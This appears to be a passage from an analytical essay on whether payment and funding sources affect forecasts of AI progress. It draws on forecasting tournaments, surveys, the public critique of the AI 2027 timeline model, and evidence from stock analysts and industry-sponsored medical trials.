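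Agreement between two teams is reassuring only if they are unlikely to make the same mistake. Reciprocal scoring can pay forecasters to hide the disagreement that a client would most want to hear about. Suppose a forecaster in 2022 thought there was a 30% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) by 2025, and knew that superforecasters typically said about 2%. Reporting 30% would have brought a penalty of about 0.08, while repeating the others' 2% would have brought almost none. AI reached that level in July 2025.

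### How paid forecasters did on AI

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, run by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), is the best test so far of paid forecasters on AI. FRI's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that it ran from June to October 2022 with 169 superforecasters and subject experts, and rewarded both accuracy and persuasive argument. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to AI achievements that later occurred.

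| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the IMO by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If we treat each row as a yes-or-no question, the average Brier penalty is about 0.82 for the superforecasters and 0.58 for the experts. Answering 50% every time would have given a penalty of 0.25. There are only four questions, and both groups' underestimation of how fast language models would improve could explain the results on all of them. Still, the participants made that mistake despite being rewarded for accuracy, and they did not correct it during months of paid argument with one another.

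Across all 38 questions, which also covered climate technology and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual participants did not beat a formula that assumed nothing would change, or one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities.

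The median forecast was more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation, the difference between an average participant and one near the top sixth. A client can get that improvement by hiring several forecasters on flat fees and taking the median of their forecasts.

We cannot tell from the tournament what effect the payments had, because FRI had no matched group of experts and superforecasters who answered the same questions without pay.

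### How unpaid forecasters did

An unpaid survey produced better AI forecasts, but they covered a much shorter period. According to AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025), 421 people answered between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, and they could skip any question. Most had heard of the survey through AI Digest's posts and newsletter. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with what happened by the end of 2025.

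| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, where 1 is a human expert's baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
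| Americans who called computers or technology the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.625% |

Some people also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. On the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of those ranges contained it, which is fairly close to 80%, but on revenue only 58% did.

The comparison doesn't show that unpaid forecasters are better than paid ones, because the survey asked about events a year away and the tournament about events up to three years away. The survey's respondents were also unusually interested in AI, and half of them expected machines to do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

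They also had newer information, because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, with a FrontierMath score far above any earlier model's. The median forecast for that benchmark was about 30% too low before the announcement and about 10% too high after it, a larger improvement in accuracy than any reward in these studies is known to have produced.

Epoch also checked whether people who expected advanced AI soon had forecast the year more accurately. On the five benchmarks, those who expected it by 2030 scored −0.014 on average, and those who expected it later scored 0.059. Higher scores are better, and the whole leaderboard ran from about −6 to 2. If the two groups were equally good forecasters, a gap this large would still appear by chance 39% of the time, so the survey gives no reason to trust either group's timelines over the other's.

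A larger survey might not settle the matter. Two people can expect the same benchmark scores and still disagree by decades about when AI will transform the economy, because one thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to useful work. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who expected AGI around 2031, and Ege Erdil of Mechanize, who has argued it is decades away.

Individual track records are similarly hard to interpret. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, acknowledged on the blog Planned Obsolescence having overestimated benchmark scores and underestimated revenue. The crowd also underestimated revenue, but its median forecast was too low on four of the five benchmarks. Some readers treated Cotra's third place as a reason to trust Cotra's longer-range views. Lifland, who helped run the survey, thought they were reading too much into so few questions.

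### Newer results

The *State of AI Report*, a yearly review of the industry, grades its own predictions a year after making them. It counts 33 successes, 13 partial successes and 23 failures among the 69 predictions it made from 2018 to 2025. Its writers choose which events to predict, and a correct prediction counts the same whether the event had seemed 90% or 10% likely. We therefore can't infer much about their skill from the 48% success rate unless we know how likely the events seemed at the time.

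AI systems now compete with the human forecasters whom donors and clients pay. On ForecastBench, FRI's ongoing test of AI forecasters, the best systems were close to superforecasters in accuracy in 2026. But on questions taken from prediction markets, where forecasters could see the market price, *The copier line* finds that 437 of 527 entries did significantly worse than if they had copied that price.

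A client who pays by Brier score may pay for nothing new, because a forecaster can earn an excellent score by copying a public price. The client should instead pay for improvement over the forecast that was already free, which requires recording that forecast on the day the work is delivered. For many AI questions, the free forecast is a Metaculus median or a trend line through past benchmark scores. The paid forecasters in FRI's tournament did not beat simple trend lines.

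### What public criticism did for *AI 2027*

Research that nobody buys can still have demanding readers. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote in *AI 2027* that their goal was "predictive accuracy", published the code behind their timeline forecast and offered money for corrections. In June 2025, titotal (2025) responded with a long critique, *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, writing as a computational physicist who had examined the code in their spare time.

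The forecast concerned a "superhuman coder", an AI that could do any coding task as well as the best engineer at a leading AI company, much faster and more cheaply. One of its two methods extrapolated from METR's measurements of the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. In a large share of the simulations, each doubling of that length took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second takes 4.05 and the third about 3.65, and an endless series of doublings takes 4.5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 45 months. The curve therefore reaches tasks of infinite length in early 2029, even before counting extra speed-ups from AI research. The date is the same whether AI could manage 15 minutes of work in 2025 or only a nanosecond.

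titotal thought this made the curve a strange choice and found little evidence for it. The data could not settle the question, because titotal fitted two curves to METR's 11 measurements and could hardly tell them apart by eye. One became infinite by 2030, and the other reached tasks of a few months.

Other problems were plain mistakes. The code was supposed to model how AI speeds up AI research, from 1.1 times the normal pace at the start to 8.5 times when the superhuman coder arrives. Halfway along, it used 3.06 instead of the 1.87 Lifland had intended. When titotal ran the calculation backwards, the result implied that AI tools had been slowing research down in 2022. titotal also found that a widely shared graph had not come from the model. A curve fitted to one benchmark was presented as part of the second method, but the code never used it and relied on dates the forecasters had chosen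 by judgement.

The AI 2027 team replied in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* and paid $500 each to titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson. The team corrected everything the two had pointed out and made a few smaller changes of its own. With Lifland's settings, these revisions moved the first method's median date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. Correcting the mistake in the research speed-up accounted for nine months of the delay.

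The team kept its faster-than-exponential curve. Lifland argued that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite score on METR's measure, so growth must eventually be faster than exponential. He now thought the team should have given that possibility more weight than its original 45%. On the nanosecond problem, the team replied that anyone who starts with a much weaker AI should also assume slower doublings at first, which would make the forecast date later. That is a reasonable defence of the idea, but the published code did not make that adjustment.

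In December 2025 the team replaced the model with one that put full automation of coding three to five years later. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) attributes the change mainly to a better treatment of how AI speeds up research, rather than to new evidence about AI. Readers can adjust the new model's settings on a website and see how the dates change.

### Whether critics can replace a client

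The critique by titotal was almost as long as the document it criticised and included about a dozen new graphs. It was about as thorough as a paying client could expect, and the AI Futures Project paid a $1,000 bounty for it, about 0.02% of the $4.49 million the project reported raising in 2025. If the critique took 100 hours, the bounty paid $10 an hour. The money was a thank-you, and a project that relied on bounties of this size to attract critics would mostly get people irritated enough to write without one.

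titotal had at first planned to ignore *AI 2027* and wait for it to fail, and looked at the code only because the scenario kept spreading. Almost a million people had visited the website within weeks. An obscure report with equally bad code might never attract a titotal, and a private forecast for an investment firm certainly would not.

Publishing the simulation's code was necessary to expose its problems, but not enough. One person who tried the simulation, and later wrote *The practical value of flawed models*, set the chance of the odd curve to about zero because it looked suspicious, but didn't notice how odd it was and missed several other problems. Hundreds of people had also commented on drafts of the scenario, but some saw only parts of it, and people who read a story for its plausibility will not necessarily check 300 lines of code.

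Paid reviewers could fill that gap, because an organiser can assign them the dull parts and wait for their answers before publishing. titotal's critique appeared 11 weeks after *AI 2027*, when most of its readers had already read it. The team could have paid two programmers to review the model for a week each without delaying publication much. Some people who followed the dispute thought the team should have submitted the model to a journal, whose editor would have chosen independent reviewers, but that would have taken months.

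Hiring forecasters who disagree is another safeguard. FutureSearch (2025), a company that contributed to the original timeline forecast, estimated that superhuman coders would take about three times as long to arrive as the AI Futures forecasters expected. The published forecast showed both estimates, so readers could see how much depended on judgement, though the scenario followed the faster one.

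Critics make mistakes too. titotal first accused the team of leaving a key estimate out of the write-up, then found it in a table and apologised. Zvi Mowshowitz was grateful for the critique but argued in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* that it sometimes demanded too close a match with past data. A client who knew no programming would have struggled to judge who was right, and might have sided with whoever sounded more confident.

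FRI, whose forecasts come from a paid panel, also changed the wording of a report after public criticism. It had reported that its AI experts gave a 28% chance to a scenario of slow AI progress by 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) objected to how FRI had worded and presented the question. FRI had actually asked the experts what share of the panel would later choose each scenario as the best match for events, a method related to reciprocal scoring. An expert who was certain that 28% would choose slow progress and 50% would choose a middle scenario would think slow progress had no chance of winning the vote.

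The same critic recalled an earlier FRI survey on existential risk in which changing the wording changed people's estimates by a factor of 750,000. Paying for accuracy would not have corrected either problem, because the forecasters were answering the questions they were asked.

### Forecasts that nobody can score in time

So far there is little good evidence that people with good short-term records also forecast the long term well, which matters to a client deciding whom to hire for a forecast of the 2030s. In FRI's tournament, participants' accuracy on the 38 settled questions barely correlated with their views on long-term risks. The most accurate quarter leaned towards neither high nor low estimates of the danger from AI. More questions settle in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and the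 experts 9%.

Scenarios can be checked as events unfold, but the person checking has a lot of freedom in how to score them. In February, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that progress was running at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*. That figure is an average across categories such as revenue and computing power. The report also discloses that averaging the individual predictions gives 75%, and taking their median gives 84%. The team preferred the category average because nearly half the predictions were about computing power. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the pace at 70% to 90%.

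The error in the shared graph also affected the grading. METR's measurements had moved at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the original model that matched the scenario, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the graph. A reader who trusted the graph would have concluded that AI was well behind schedule.

It is also hard to decide which parts of a scenario should count when judging its accuracy. In AXRP's podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the team tried to describe what was most likely on the most important points, but many specific details were bound to be unlikely. Ten independent details that each have a 70% chance will all come true less than 3% of the time, so nearly every detailed scenario would fail if graders required every detail to be right. If they excused enough wrong details, almost any scenario could pass.

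Outsiders who grade such work face the same delay. After two years, the scorecard *Situational Awareness* (2026) marked three of the eight main predictions in Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay as on track, one as clearly wrong, and four as still open or too early to grade.

Even when the date arrives, one result can't show whether a forecaster reasoned well or was lucky. The AI Futures team moved its dates earlier twice in 2026. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, largely because coding agents had improved faster than expected. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported that all the forecasters now thought an AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff would probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately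 slowed things down. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly thanks to AI.

If that happens, the original model, bug included, will have come closer than the corrected one, which pointed to late 2029 for a less demanding milestone. A client who paid by results would then reward the uncorrected version. Luck of this kind cancels out over many forecasts, but advanced AI will arrive only once. By comparison, the Good Judgment Project needed about nine months and more than 100 questions to identify its superforecasters each season, according to Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023).

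Strategy research is harder still to check, because a recommendation is about something that may never happen. Suppose a researcher argues that a treaty would cut the chance of an AI disaster from 10% to 5%. If governments sign it and no disaster follows, that outcome was likely even without the treaty. Telling the two probabilities apart reliably would take several hundred worlds with the treaty and several hundred without it. A client who buys a forecast of AI companies' revenue next year can check it once the year is over and refuse to pay if it was bad, but a client who buys the treaty study has to judge it by its argument, as a donor would.

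## Do conclusions follow whoever pays?

Forecasters have more room to please whoever pays them when nobody can score their forecasts for ten years. In comparisons of AI forecasts so far, people with different kinds of employer mostly give similar forecasts, while people who share a donor can disagree by decades. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of money. Studies of stock analysts and drug trials come closer to isolating it, and in both fields conclusions lean towards the payer.

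### Why a payer and a conclusion might match

Suppose staff at an AI company expect advanced AI in 2032 on average and professors expect it in 2045. People who expected AI soon may have applied to the company while others saw no reason to. The company may have hired the applicants it agreed with. Or the staff may have changed what they say since the company began paying them, because they sincerely changed their minds or because they keep their doubts to themselves.

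A survey taken on one day would show the same 13-year gap in all three cases. To tell them apart, a researcher needs to know what people thought earlier. Someone who joined out of agreement expected AI in the early 2030s before applying and still does. If the company selected people by their forecasts, the applicants it rejected will have forecast later dates than the ones it hired. A person's own forecast should move after the money starts only if payment changes what people say, and it would perhaps move back when the money stops.

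How a reader should correct for the gap depends on its cause. Selection can shift a field's average by years without anyone changing their mind, as in the earlier example of 200 researchers. A reader can correct for that by asking people outside the funded group. Asking more people helps less if each of them is adjusting their answer to suit a funder.

Company staff may also know more than professors. If they expect advanced AI sooner because they have used unreleased models, a reader who moves their forecasts towards the professors' to correct for bias will make them less accurate.

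### Early comparisons of AI predictions

The first large comparison of AI forecasters grouped them by expertise, not funding. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, from a database going back to 1950. They reported that 21 of 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of 33 non-expert predictions (39%) put it 16 to 25 years away, and concluded that the two groups were indistinguishable.

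Armstrong and Sotala also considered two ways in which self-interest might bias a predicted date. A researcher who says that AI is about 20 years away gets credit for working on something important, and probably won't be proved wrong during their career. The cluster of predictions at that distance was weak evidence for this. People might also predict that AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. Armstrong and Sotala rejected this second idea because only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

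Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts rested on a spreadsheet error. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* points out that the published data had no column for whether a person was an expert. They had apparently used a column for how each prediction was made instead, in which "expert authority" meant roughly that someone had relied on expert intuition without giving further reasons. The futurist Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, among others, therefore appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed they had made a mistake.

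Armstrong sorted the predictions by the kind of person who made them. People working specifically on AGI put human-level AI 10 to 25 years away in 54% of cases, futurists in 47%, other AI researchers in 27% and everyone else in 13%. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* gives median dates for the predictions made since 2000.

| Group | Predictions since 2000 | Median date |
|---|---|---|
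| Futurists | 6 | 2031 |
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 |
| Others | 6 | 2101 |

AI Impacts attributed the gaps mainly to self-selection. Its *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that people who are hopeful about AI are more likely to enter the field, and that the most hopeful of them choose AGI. Most published predictions come from these two groups, so if this is right, the predictions as a whole are too early, perhaps by decades. AI Impacts acknowledged that the gaps could also come from expertise, wishful thinking or the usual tendency to underestimate how long projects take.

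The samples are tiny, and the predictions were made over at least 12 years, so some people had seen much more progress than others. AI Impacts also grouped people by field rather than by payer, so these medians can't be used to compare AGI researchers on university salaries with those living on donors' grants or savings.

### Forecasts by employer in FRI's expert panel

The best current data come from FRI's expert panel, which includes people from industry, universities and policy groups. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that 339 experts answered at least one of the first three surveys: 76 computer scientists, 76 people in industry, 68 economists and 119 people in policy. FRI also invited 67 superforecasters and surveyed members of the public.

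Murphy and colleagues compared each pair of expert groups on every question where a higher or lower answer clearly meant more AI progress. Only 32 of the 408 comparisons (7.8%) were statistically significant at the 5% level. Industry staff did not systematically expect faster progress than academics, and economists were not systematically more sceptical than the other groups. Experts disagreed a great deal, but mostly with others in their own group.

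Murphy and colleagues describe 7.8%, or 32 significant results, as similar to what chance would produce. Chance alone would give about 20, so 32 is somewhat high. But the same people answered many related questions, and a few unusual respondents could have affected several comparisons. The tests are also weak. With about 70 people in each group, a test will usually miss a gap smaller than roughly a third of a standard deviation. For example, if individual forecasts of the share of work hours AI will assist have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, and industry staff expect four points more than economists, a test would usually miss the difference.

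"Industry" is also a broad category. Only 20 of the 76 industry members worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Someone at a small software firm may have no more to gain from a prediction of rapid progress than a professor does. People at leading AI laboratories made up 18% of those FRI invited but 8% of those who answered, so the staff whose pay depends most directly on AI were the least well represented.

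Company leaders do expect faster progress than the panel. According to Murphy and colleagues, they predict human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, whereas the panel's average answer for the most rapid of three scenarios by 2030 was 23%. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* objects that those answers may not be probabilities. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* says that company leaders have the best view of the next generation of AI but that it is unclear what they mean by AGI. These leaders also have the most shares to sell and staff to recruit. Their early dates could reflect better information, self-interest or the optimism that led them to start or run an AI company.

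### A partial test of donor ties

For FRI's panel, Murphy and colleagues recorded whether each person had ties to effective altruism, the movement that much of the donor money comes from. They counted anyone who endorsed the movement, worked on AI safety or other catastrophic risks, or had received funding connected with the movement, directly or through an employer. By this broad definition, 28% of respondents had ties, compared with 14% of those invited.

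People with these ties were therefore much more willing to take part. Murphy and colleagues reduced the weight of these people's answers to 12% of the total and found no meaningful change in the overall results.

That is reassuring about the panel's averages but is little evidence about whether donors influence people. Suppose the respondents with ties gave rapid progress a 35% chance on average, and everyone else gave it 20%. The overall average would be 24.2% before the adjustment and 21.8% after it. A 15-point gap between the two groups would thus move the result by less than three points, which most readers would call no meaningful change. It would help if FRI published the two groups' forecasts side by side. Even that comparison wouldn't isolate donors' influence, because the group with ties would include people who had never received a donor's money and people who chose AI safety because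 they already expected AI soon.

Open Philanthropy helped fund the survey itself. FRI paid all the panel members, whatever their employer, and rewarded accuracy on questions that would resolve soon enough to be scored. Any pressure from FRI or its donors would therefore affect every group and would not appear as a difference between them.

### Economists and AI staff on growth

In a separate survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) questioned 69 economists, 27 people in the AI industry, 25 AI policy researchers and 38 superforecasters between October 2025 and February 2026. Most of the published results combine the industry and policy respondents as "AI experts", so readers cannot tell whether people paid by AI companies answered differently from those paid by think tanks.

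Economists, AI experts and superforecasters had the same median forecast for American economic growth over the five years to 2030, 2.5% a year. But for the late 2040s, assuming rapid AI progress, the median was 3.5% among economists, 4.0% among superforecasters and 5.3% among AI experts.

People who work on AI expect larger effects from very capable AI than economists do, as they would if self-interest shaped their forecasts. But they may also have thought harder about what such systems could do, while economists know more about why new technology has usually taken decades to raise growth. The public, which has no obvious stake in AI companies, also gave a higher forecast than economists did, at 4.5%.

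Who chose to take part could have affected these numbers. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, and 147 completed the survey, about 3%. They paid experts $100 an hour for a task that took eight hours on average. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited. Adjusting for experience and region had little effect on the results, but Karger and colleagues could not adjust for opinions about AI that they had not recorded.

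### Superforecasters have moved towards the experts and past them

Superforecasters are a useful comparison because they were chosen for accuracy on other subjects, so fewer of them depend on AI for a living. In FRI's first three surveys, their forecasts were statistically indistinguishable from the experts' on 69% of the relevant questions. They expected less progress than the experts on 26% and more on 4%. One could have read this as a sign that experts exaggerate their own field's progress.

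Later surveys make that reading harder to defend. The table's first two rows come from the 2025 surveys, the third from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), and the last from its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

| Median forecast | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of US ride-hailing trips by autonomous vehicles, 2030 | 20% | 8% | 12% |
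| Share of sales of new US drugs from AI-discovered drugs, 2040 | 25% | 45% | 15% |
| Year AI completes eight-hour software tasks with 80% success | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Chance by 2050 of an AI-driven event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | 62% | 70% | 35% |

In spring 2026, superforecasters also gave a slightly earlier median date for AGI than experts did, 2047 against 2050, assuming it arrives this century. If experts' careers were making them exaggerate AI's progress or dangers, they should have given earlier dates and higher risks than people without those careers. They did the opposite on these questions, though the superforecasters may by then have read the same reports and talked to the same people as the experts.

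FRI asked the same people twice, nine months apart, to rate how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a scale where 7 is the most important technology of a decade and 8 the most important of a century. The average expected rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. FRI's posts on these surveys do not break down the answers by employer. But most respondents presumably had the same employer both times, so news about AI is a more likely cause of the rise than a change in who paid them.

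### Epoch AI and the AI Futures Project

Epoch AI gets nearly all its listed donations from Coefficient Giving, while the AI Futures Project depends on the Survival and Flourishing Fund and private donors. If donors determined forecast dates, researchers within each group should give similar dates, and those dates should differ between the groups.

Epoch AI's researchers don't agree with one another. An episode of the group's podcast, *Epoch After Hours*, is called "Is it 3 years, or 3 decades away?" In *AI Timelines*, a 2023 discussion on the forum LessWrong, three forecasters estimated how many years it would take for AI to be able to do 99% of the jobs that people then did entirely remotely. Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, had a median of 4 years, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy had 13, and Ege Erdil of Epoch had 40.

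Erdil's employer got most of its donations from Cotra's employer, yet Erdil expected advanced AI to take three times as long to arrive as Cotra did. A donor that insisted on agreement would not have tolerated this difference, but a donor could also fund a sceptic because it wanted its own view challenged.

The AI Futures Project has generally published earlier dates for advanced AI than Erdil has. But according to Epoch AI, Erdil and the project's researcher Eli Lifland disagree largely about how far to trust benchmarks. Either man could have held his view with funding from either donor.

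We can't work out the effect of money from these differences. Kokotajlo expected AI within a few years before he founded the AI Futures Project, so its donors could read his views before they chose to support him. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians from as early as 2018, years before the project existed. Epoch mostly hires people to collect data and doesn't need them to agree on when advanced AI will arrive. Jaan Tallinn and the fund he finances have given to both groups, so their donors also overlap. And there are only two groups to compare, which differ in size, purpose, friends and methods as well as donors.

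Even the dates are hard to compare, because forecasters are predicting different milestones. AI that can do 99% of remote jobs, AI that replaces a company's programmers and AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental work could arrive years apart. FutureSearch (2026) used the last of these definitions to plot several forecasters' changing dates on one chart, and admitted that the definition did not quite fit some of them.

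### Forecasts that moved while the donors stayed the same

A forecast that moves against a payer's apparent interest is better evidence of independence than one that happens to disagree with the payer. The AI Futures Project is the best documented case. Its best-known work is titled *AI 2027*, and its donors worry that dangerous AI may come soon, so later dates would seem to weaken its appeal to them. Yet in December 2025 it published a model that put full automation of coding three to five years later than before. In 2026 it moved its dates earlier again, though its summer update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, described the change as slight.

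Forecasters with different funding sources changed their timelines in the same directions at about the same times. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) tracks individual forecasters and shows that only Benjamin Todd moved his forecast earlier during 2025. Everyone who changed a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. Tracking individuals avoids a problem with field-wide averages, which can shift when different people respond. The shared pattern suggests that forecasters were responding to the same news, such as better coding agents, or to one another.

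FRI's work is another example, since Open Philanthropy helped pay for both surveys described above. The surveys mainly found that the typical expert expects much slower progress than company leaders do, and that most respondents expect economic growth to stay close to its historical trend. Neither finding makes a large budget for AI risk look more urgent. But a donor may benefit from appearing open-minded, and we can't tell from a few unwelcome findings how many others went unpublished.

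In 2023, as an OpenAI employee, Kokotajlo expected AI to be able to do nearly all remote jobs by about 2027. When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, he had left the company for donor-funded work, and his median date for AGI was 2028. If OpenAI's money had been leading him to forecast earlier dates, one might have expected a bigger change after he left. But he is only one person, and both OpenAI and his later donors were comfortable with short timelines.

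### Stock analysts

Finance has much better data, because thousands of analysts forecast the same companies' earnings and learn within months whether they were right. In *Analyzing the Analysts* (2003), Harrison Hong and Jeffrey Kubik followed roughly 12,000 analysts at 600 American brokerages between 1983 and 2000. They compared each analyst's forecasts with those of others covering the same companies, then looked at which analysts moved to more or less prestigious brokerages.

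Accurate analysts had better careers, but among equally accurate analysts, those who were more optimistic than the consensus were more likely to move up. Optimism mattered more and accuracy mattered less both when analysts covered companies whose shares their own brokerage had helped to sell and during the stock-market boom of the late 1990s.

Hong and Kubik did not assign optimism at random, so employers may have rewarded optimistic analysts for other qualities, such as a talent for winning customers. The study also measures what employers rewarded, which is only indirect evidence that analysts made their forecasts more optimistic to get the reward.

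In *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* (1999), Roni Michaely and Kent Womack studied American companies that first sold shares to the public in 1990 and 1991. The underwriter, the bank that manages such a sale, earns a fee from the company and hopes for more business. In the months after a sale, analysts at the underwriter issued about 50% more "buy" recommendations than analysts at other brokerages. The shares they recommended then did worse than those the other analysts recommended.

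Investors allowed for some of the bias in underwriters' recommendations. Share prices rose by 2.7% on average when an underwriter's analyst recommended a company and by 4.4% when an unaffiliated analyst did. Readers of AI forecasts can make a similar allowance only if they know who paid for the forecasts.

Michaely and Womack also compared each bank with itself. Most banks' recommendations did better on other banks' clients than on their own, so differences in analysts' skill between banks don't fully explain the poor results. Selection could still explain some of the pattern. A company looking for an underwriter may choose the bank whose analysts are most enthusiastic about it, and that bank will often have overestimated the company, so its analysts' bad advice would be sincere.

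The career incentives probably carry over to AI. A young forecaster may hope for a job at Anthropic or a grant from Coefficient, and an employer that can't check a forecast for 2036 has to judge the person in other ways. Hong and Kubik found that accuracy protected analysts' careers to some extent, and long-range AI forecasters have less of that protection. The underwriters most resemble a group that sells evaluations to an AI company and wants another contract. Their case is a poor guide to philanthropy, since a foundation earns no fee when a forecaster predicts early AI. Both studies also predate a 2003 settlement in which ten large banks agreed to separate their research from their investment banking.

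### Company-sponsored medical studies

The largest body of evidence on whether conclusions follow funding comes from medicine. In 2017 Andreas Lundh, Joel Lexchin and colleagues updated *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review for Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical evidence. The review combined 75 papers that each compared drug or device studies paid for by manufacturers with studies paid for in other ways.

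Company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to report that the product worked (95% interval 1.19 to 1.37), and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (95% interval 1.19 to 1.51). If 50 of every 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would.

The sponsored studies did about as well as other studies on standard quality checks such as random assignment, and somewhat better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who had received which treatment. A company can meet these standards and still favour its product, for example by comparing it with too low a dose of a rival drug or by leaving a disappointing trial unpublished. The conclusions of sponsored studies also matched their results less often, which suggests that some of the bias came from how the results were written up.

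The review cannot show that money caused the whole difference. Companies pay for expensive trials of products that already look promising, while a university may test an older drug that nobody expects much from. Sponsored products could therefore succeed more often even if every researcher were impartial.

AI forecasters have at least as much freedom in designing their studies as medical researchers do. They choose what counts as AGI, which trend to extend and which scenario to describe in detail, and each choice can move the forecast date by years without the forecaster saying anything false. The gap between a forecast's results and its stated conclusions also matters, because most people read only the summary.

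The size of the medical effect does not carry over to AI forecasting. A drug company knows which result it wants because it sells the drug. An AI company that pays for a test of its own model is in a similar position, but it is harder to tell what result a donor such as Coefficient wants. Donors worried about AI might prefer early dates for advanced AI because they make the work urgent, or later ones because they leave time for the work to succeed. A researcher who wanted to please them might not know which dates they prefer.

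### How reputation can distort a forecast

Forecasters may shade their views even when the payer wants only accuracy, because they also want the payer to think they are good at forecasting. In *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting* (2006), Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen found that concern for reputation can pull forecasts towards the consensus, while competition for a single prize pushes them away from it.

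Suppose the consensus date for advanced AI is 2040, and a forecaster's private evidence points to 2030. If the forecaster trusts the two equally, the honest forecast is 2035. Readers who expect honesty will infer from this forecast that the private evidence pointed to 2030. When advanced AI arrives, they will judge the forecaster's talent by how close 2030 was to the actual date.

The forecaster's own best guess is 2035, so they would rather readers believe their evidence pointed to 2035. An honest forecaster with that evidence would publish the midpoint between 2035 and the consensus of 2040. The forecaster therefore publishes mid-2037, which is two and a half years closer to the consensus than what they believe.

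Readers who understand that forecasters lean towards the consensus will allow for it, so it no longer misleads them. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, forecasts then become vaguer instead. A forecaster might credibly say "the 2030s", but readers could not trust the extra precision of "2035".

A single prize rewards exaggeration instead, as in the forecasting contests described earlier. A forecaster who stays near 2040 competes with many similar forecasts, but one who says 2032 may have no close rivals if AI comes early.

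AI forecasters have incentives both to agree with their peers and to stand out. Someone who wants a steady job at a research institute may not want to look foolish beside colleagues, while someone who wants a large audience may do better with a striking date. The model also assumes that readers eventually see the outcome. But a grantmaker deciding on a renewal next year can compare a forecast for 2036 only with other forecasts or their own opinion, which probably strengthens the incentive to agree. Grantees could then cluster around their donor's date even if the donor never asked them to and would have welcomed disagreement.

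### Evidence that would settle the matter

Researchers could track the same forecasters as their source of pay changes. FRI's panel suits this because it surveys people repeatedly and asks for their affiliation. Suppose 50 members join AI companies over three years, and their average forecast for AGI moves three years earlier. Over the same period, the average for similar members who don't change employers moves two years earlier. News about AI would explain the two years that both groups share, and the remaining year might be due to the new employer.

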